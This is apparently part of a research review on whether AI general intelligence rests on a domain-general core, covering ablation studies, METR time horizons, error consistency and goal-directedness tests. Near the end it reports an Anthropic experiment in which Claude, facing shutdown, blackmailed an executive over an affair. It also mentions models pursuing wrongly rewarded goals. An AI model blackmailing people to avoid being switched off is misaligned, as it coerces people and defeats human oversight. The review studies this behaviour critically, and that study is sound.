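### Machinery that several tasks share

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same units to work out what people think and what they mean. Working out what someone means, which linguists call pragmatics, may require some idea of their state of mind, for example when "lovely weather" is a complaint about the rain.

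Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote stories with the help of a language model and used them to find social units in 20 models. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to predict where Tom will look first. A matching story is about an outdated printed bus timetable, which involves false information but nobody's beliefs. The researchers then set the social units to zero.

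Removing the social units damaged the models' social reasoning and pragmatics more than removing the least responsive units did. This suggests that the two abilities share some machinery. But only about three of the researchers' eight methods for choosing the social units produced clear differences from the control. The damage to pragmatics was also not clearly greater than the damage to general language ability.

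Removing the social units impaired a third ability about as much: keeping track of where objects are as they move between containers. This makes sense, since a model that loses track of the keys can't work out what Tom wrongly believes about them. The effect on analogies was less consistent. The shared units may therefore do something fairly specific, such as recording where things are, that helps with many tasks without being general reasoning. They would then resemble the counting mechanism that evolution might favour because several modules need it.

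Grammar provides a clearer example of reuse. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units that respond to 67 points of English grammar in seven models. In English, a verb must agree with its subject ("the dogs bark"), a word like "these" with its noun, and "herself" with the person it refers to. These three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, compared with 6% to 8% for other points of grammar.

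The models also reused some of these units across languages. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Training evidently does not produce a new mechanism for every language when an existing one works.

But the reuse had limits even within English grammar. The most general unit in any model was among the most responsive for 52 of the 67 points. Removing the units for a given point lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, and in one model the effect was almost absent. These findings show that models reuse components across tasks that need the same operation. We can infer little from them about whether planning a journey and proving a theorem also have an operation in common.

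### Models that send text to different experts

Developers build some specialisation into mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many groups of parameters, called experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested whether the experts have separate functions in Cohere's Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts in each layer. The router chooses eight of these experts for each token, and one further expert is always active.

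Salomone and colleagues recorded which experts the router favoured for mathematics, computer code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They picked 16 for each subject and wrote down their predictions before disabling any. A group counted as a module only if disabling it did more damage to its own subject than disabling random groups of 16 did, and at most a third as much damage to any related subject.

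Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Without it, the model's uncertainty about the next token of Arabic text rose from the equivalent of choosing among about eight equally likely options to choosing among 49. The damage to its English was less than a quarter as great. Whether several other groups passed depended on which texts the researchers used, how they measured the damage and how strict their statistics were. The Spanish group, for example, looked like a module with one collection of texts but not with another.

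Disabling the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a test of general reasoning. Salomone and colleagues think the two kinds of reasoning share machinery, while a language such as Arabic is easier to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary. But the tests had only 25 and 80 questions, and the general one includes some mathematics.

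If the model had a core among its experts, it might be in the ones that all kinds of text use most. When Salomone and colleagues disabled up to 32 of these, accuracy on the general reasoning test fell gradually, by only about 11 percentage points in total. The 16 experts most closely associated with general reasoning also mattered no more than randomly chosen ones for predicting general-reasoning text. In both cases, other experts can apparently perform most of the same functions.

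This is evidence against a core among the experts that the router chooses between. But the researchers disabled experts by stopping the router from choosing them, so they could not disable the expert that is always on. They also left attention intact. Because the always-on expert and attention process every token, they are better candidates for a core than the experts the researchers disabled.

### A model with four specialists

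AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, went further and modelled each expert's role on a network in the human brain. They took a language model with about a billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, one for each expert. The four experts were meant to handle language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, with the logic expert corresponding to the MD network. In each layer, a router sends each token to one expert.

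The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers, in which another AI model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it. They then trained the router on the same answers, and finally the whole system on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The experts largely kept their specialities, even though the labelled answers made up well under 1% of the training material.

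The table shows average scores on six tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, for systems built from two different starting models.

| System | Built from OLMo-2 (%) | Built from Llama-3.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model without experts | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Four experts with randomly assigned sentences | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| Four specialised experts | 38.7 | 36.3 |

Specialisation seems to have helped slightly, or at least done no harm. Scores rose by about another point when the researchers removed the expert they thought least relevant to each test. A later version of the work, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), reports that removing the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On two broader tests, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several.

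The researchers also tried the contrasts that neuroscientists use to find networks in the brain. Comparing hard sums with easy ones mostly picked out units in the logic expert. This shows that the contrast can find MD-like units, at least in a small model whose designers put them there. But the social stories did not pick out the social expert, perhaps because there were too few stories.

The logic expert is named after a brain network that people use for many kinds of difficult task, but this system uses it mostly for mathematics and logic. If it worked like the human network, removing it should also make the system worse at difficult social problems. This could be tested by removing the expert and giving the system easy and hard problems of each kind.

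All four experts, like the members of a team of AI agents, began as copies of a model that could already write, calculate and answer questions about people, so their success does not show that narrow parts are enough.

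## When coherent agency would appear in AI on each view

Nobody has found a domain-general core in a trained language model, though the searches so far could have missed one. Watching how AI systems behave as they improve could also help us choose between the four views, because each implies something different about when coherent agency should appear.

### Four predictions

If general ability is a single capacity that pursues goals, as Ruthenis argues, coherent agency should appear abruptly and in every domain at about the same time. A system that learned to manage a software project for a month should soon be able to manage a drug trial or an election campaign too, because the same component would guide all three. Ruthenis allows for a delay between when the core forms and when its effects become visible, so uneven progress before the core takes over would not refute the view. Ruthenis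 would find it much harder to explain a system that could stay coherent for months in some domains but remained incapable in others year after year.

If many specialised parts are enough, coherent agency should grow unevenly across domains, because each domain would need its own parts and developers would have more data and better tests for some domains than for others. For example, an AI might run a warehouse for a year while still being unable to organise a children's party.

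On Duncan's view, the parts can be excellent while behaviour remains disorganised. Coherent agency should then appear as a system gets better at holding a goal, dividing it into sub-goals and returning to it after an interruption, and these improvements should help wherever the parts are already good. The mathematician David Mumford describes how slowly these abilities develop in people. His *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) links planning to the insulation of long nerve fibres, which proceeds quickly in the first five years of life and again in adolescence. Five-year-olds can remember past events and look forward to future ones, but they can't yet make plans that contain smaller plans or fallbacks.

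Mumford compares language models to a brain without a frontal lobe. A scaffold might partly replace the missing function by giving the model its next sub-goal, so the same model could be coherent in one scaffold and incoherent in another. Supplying sub-goals is not enough, however, if nothing detects that the plan has failed.

Drexler's model of AI services implies that agency will appear where people build it, so the timing would depend on what customers want and what developers train. Lasting goals in systems that nobody had trained or set up to pursue them would count against this view.

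### What compact and ensemble intelligence imply about speed

AI should improve faster under the compact hypothesis than under the ensemble hypothesis, because each improvement would also help with AI research and gains could build on each other.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* gives an economic reason to expect slow progress if intelligence is an ensemble. In activities that resemble betting, such as selling insurance, each improvement in accuracy earns much less than the one before. An insurer gains a lot by reducing its error about accident rates from 10% to 1%, but little more by reducing it to 0.1%. That last improvement might still be worth buying if it also helped with medicine and farming, but if it helped only with insurance, investors might stop paying for better AI long before it was far more intelligent than people.

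According to the essay itself, this doesn't hold everywhere. A slight advantage can bring very large gains when the winner takes most of the rewards, and prediction is only one part of intelligence.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems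 that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

This pace fits the compact hypothesis, but an ensemble could produce it too. A system specialized in writing and testing AI code could help developers train specialists for every other domain. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence about whether intelligence is compact.

### How steady gains can look like a sudden arrival

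It would be easier to compare the four predictions if success at long tasks rose in step with a system's underlying ability. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the system must get all of them right, and that each step succeeds independently with probability p. Then

chance of finishing = pⁿ,

and the system has even odds of finishing when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If a system gets each step right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step job without a mistake. At 0.999, it has about the same chance of finishing a 693-step job. Few users would notice the difference on any single step, but the system can finish jobs ten times as long.

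The table shows what happens if developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, say once a year.

| Chance of an error at each step | Steps at even odds | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.125% | 554 | 94% | 54% |
| 0.0625% | 1,109 | 97% | 73% |

A company whose projects take 500 steps would find the system almost useless at first and fairly dependable four years later. The company might conclude that something new had appeared inside the system, as Ruthenis predicts, even though the system had improved steadily the whole time.

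The same arithmetic can make agency seem to arrive one domain at a time, as the many-parts view predicts, even when every domain relies on the same component. If customer service mostly involves 50-step jobs and engineering mostly 500-step jobs, one improvement that helps both equally will make agents useful in customer service years before it makes them useful in engineering.

Real agents can also correct mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in one step out of 100 but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an uncorrected error, and the length of job the agent has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking could therefore let an agent complete jobs ten times as long without improving any of its specialised skills, as we would expect on the shared-control view. A scaffold that tests a program after every change can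 do some of this checking.

### Ord's half-life and its limits

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to real AI agents, using data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In that paper, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time needed for tasks on which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. Human working time serves here as a measure of difficulty, and an agent often finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

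In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

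The theory also predicts horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 is close enough to the prediction given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

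People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes. But the data combined people of different abilities, and the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks even if each person had a constant failure rate.

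Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the chance of success takes the form

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which suggest that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on.

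Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If its failure rate is constant, it should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. If k is 0.6, this 99% horizon falls to less than a minute and a half. But on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, its chance of success is about 20% if k is 0.6, compared with about 6% if the failure rate is constant. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so Ord regards estimates at that level of reliability as deeply uncertain.

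Even the falling failure rate may be an illusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks of each length and eight hours on the rest, it will succeed on 55% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that gave 55% success at two hours would give only 9% at eight, so the agent's failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

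Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual success curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks provide more information. If an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 fell between these extremes. It always solved about a third of the roughly two-hour tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

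Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found signs in the older data that, for five leading models, the average failure rate *rose* over at least part of a task's length. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had estimated the human times. Concluding that the failure rate rose also requires assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, and the same pattern could appear if human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao recommends testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

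This is directly relevant to the shared-control view. An agent that gradually loses track of its goal should fail more often as it works, while one that learns from its early mistakes should fail less often. Researchers can't yet tell which describes current agents.

### Time horizons up to November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

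In the simple model of independent steps, a tenfold increase requires only a tenfold fall in the error rate, such as from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Steady improvement could therefore explain the record without a new component, but an improving core could also produce a smooth curve.

Steady growth can surprise even people who expect it. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too low. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In November the highest figure was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

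Measuring task difficulty by how long humans take can also make AI progress look more abrupt than it is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A system that improved steadily would seem to jump suddenly from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks.

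The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

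Progress at real companies looks slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often has unclear aims, depends on other people and requires knowledge of what happened last month.

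These tests measure how well agents reach goals that METR supplies. Each agent combines a model with a scaffold, so a long horizon does not show that the model alone can keep pursuing a goal. Kwa and colleagues attributed the early growth partly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Those improvements fit the shared-control prediction but could also come from better parts.

### Uneven levels, similar rates

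A year earlier, METR had looked for similar trends outside its own tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double the distance or time between failures. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

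A 50-fold gap is fewer than six doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use would be about two years behind software. The many-parts view predicts such uneven growth, but the similar rates suggest that something common to these domains, such as better models or more computing power, drove much of the progress.

Some of the gap also had little to do with planning. The developers of one computer-use benchmark found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. An agent might have understood the task and chosen the right button but clicked beside it. In such cases, a weak specialised part limits agency, and holding goals better would not help.

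These results are evidence against a capacity that had already made AI roughly equally good in all domains. They are weaker evidence against Ruthenis, who thought the language models of 2023 had no core. Many of the estimates also relied on guesses about how long people would take to do the tasks, and METR's data covered few domains in which AI was doing badly.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

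An agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal makes consistent mistakes, while a disorganised one makes different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds separately. They used a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 110 four times. Its average squared error is 100, all from bias. A second model answers 90, 110, 90 and 110. Its average answer is correct, so its average squared error, also 100, comes entirely from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

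Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models usually answered each question at least 30 times. The tests included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from inconsistency. This was partly because hard questions require more reasoning. But even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

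Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though the trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster. They seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

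These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a more intelligent system will automatically pursue one goal more consistently. They fit better with the shared-control view, on which a system's ability to keep pursuing a goal can lag behind its knowledge of what the goal is. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number, as the theory predicts, so a scaffold that averages answers could make a system somewhat more consistent. But an agent usually can't average several attempts at an action such as sending an email.

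A model can become more dependable even as its error-incoherence rises. If bias² falls from 100 to 10 and variance falls from 100 to 30, total error falls from 200 to 40, but variance's share of it rises from 50% to 75%. The study's measure also covers only errors. An agent that succeeds at 95 of 100 tasks and fails the others in random ways is still pursuing its goals coherently most of the time.

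Hägele and colleagues mostly studied tasks with known right answers and believed training had rewarded roughly the right things. If developers reward the wrong outcome, a more capable model may pursue it very consistently, and Hägele and colleagues expect this sort of bias to become more important. The models they tested date from 2025, so the findings may not apply to agents in late 2026.

### Tests of goals and preferences

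Other experiments test whether models try to reach a goal as well as they can. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues compared models' results on whole tasks with the abilities they showed on parts of those tasks. For example, a model might be able to measure blocks accurately and build a tower, but measure carelessly when asked to build the tallest tower. Most models did not fully use their abilities. How fully a model used them was fairly similar from task to task, and encouragement changed it only moderately.

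That similarity looks like a general trait, as we would expect on the single-capacity and shared-control views. But the models performed worse than their own abilities allowed, so the ability to solve parts of a problem is at least partly separate from the tendency to apply that ability to the whole.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, examined models' preferences by repeatedly asking them which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and larger models broke this rule less often. Their choices also fitted a single scale of value surprisingly well. This is some evidence that stable preferences can emerge without anyone designing them, which would be less likely if Drexler's prediction were right. However, a model can rank hypothetical outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about.

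Answers can also vary more when the response format is open-ended. Hägele and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in almost every sample to a question about being disconnected. A model's preferences may be orderly on average even if its individual answers are not, but an agent acts on individual answers.

Mumford describes two of Anthropic's experiments that came closer to real agency. In one, Claude worked as an office assistant instructed to further a company's goals. It read emails that revealed an executive's affair, learned that the executive was going to switch it off, and resorted to blackmail. In the other, Claude ran an office vending machine and was supposed to earn enough to keep going. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it ordered a supply of them and lost its money when they didn't sell.

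The blackmail case shows that a model can find a harmful means to an end without instructions to use it, while in the vending machine case a model easily stopped pursuing an aim it had been given in plain words. Both fit uneven progress better than the sudden arrival of a general planner, but each is a single case and the models have improved since. A group of agents can also pursue a goal coherently. In August 2026, METR reported that many separate OpenAI agents had pursued a common aim.

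### The mathematical results of 2026

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* predicts that systems without a core of general intelligence will be useless for intellectual progress, and in particular for alignment research. This prediction is easier to check against what AI systems have done so far.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

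In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how the proof settled a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

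AI systems have therefore made major contributions to research. Either such work doesn't need a core, or the systems that did it have one.

If general intelligence doesn't need a domain-general core, a large enough collection of specialised skills can produce new mathematics. Ruthenis thought such a collection would take too many resources to grow. Language models have been found to use largely separate neurons for different domains, which fits the view that no core is needed, though the finding comes from short, familiar problems. Alpöge's guidance may also have supplied, at least early on, some of the direction a core is supposed to provide.

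If recent models already have a core, Ruthenis could still claim that research requires one. Developers have trained these models to reason and act far more than they trained GPT-4, and a weak core would be hard to recognise. But then the sudden jump that Ruthenis feared from an agency overhang has not happened, and researchers have been able to use and study these models while many of their other abilities remained limited.

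Mathematics is also a special case in practice, because Lean can check a proof whatever the goals of the system that wrote it, so people can use the result without trusting that system. There is no comparable check for a proposal for aligning a powerful AI. Ruthenis's pessimism about automating alignment research may therefore still be justified, even though the broader claim about intellectual progress needs one of these two revisions.

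### Checkable and open-ended work

If the mathematical results came from a strong core, similar ability should soon appear in subjects where nobody can check the answers automatically, but it may not if the results came from specialised skills.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives examples from METR's newest tests. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers also asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful.

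Training offers a simple explanation for why models are better at some tasks than others. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which is easiest when a computer can recognise them. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear. Drexler's model and the many-parts view both predict more ability where developers have trained for it. A single capacity could produce the same pattern while it was still weak. But that explanation will become less plausible the longer the gap between mathematics and harder-to-check tasks lasts as mathematical ability grows.

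Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two ratings are too few to tell whether open-ended work is catching up with mathematics or falling further behind, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.
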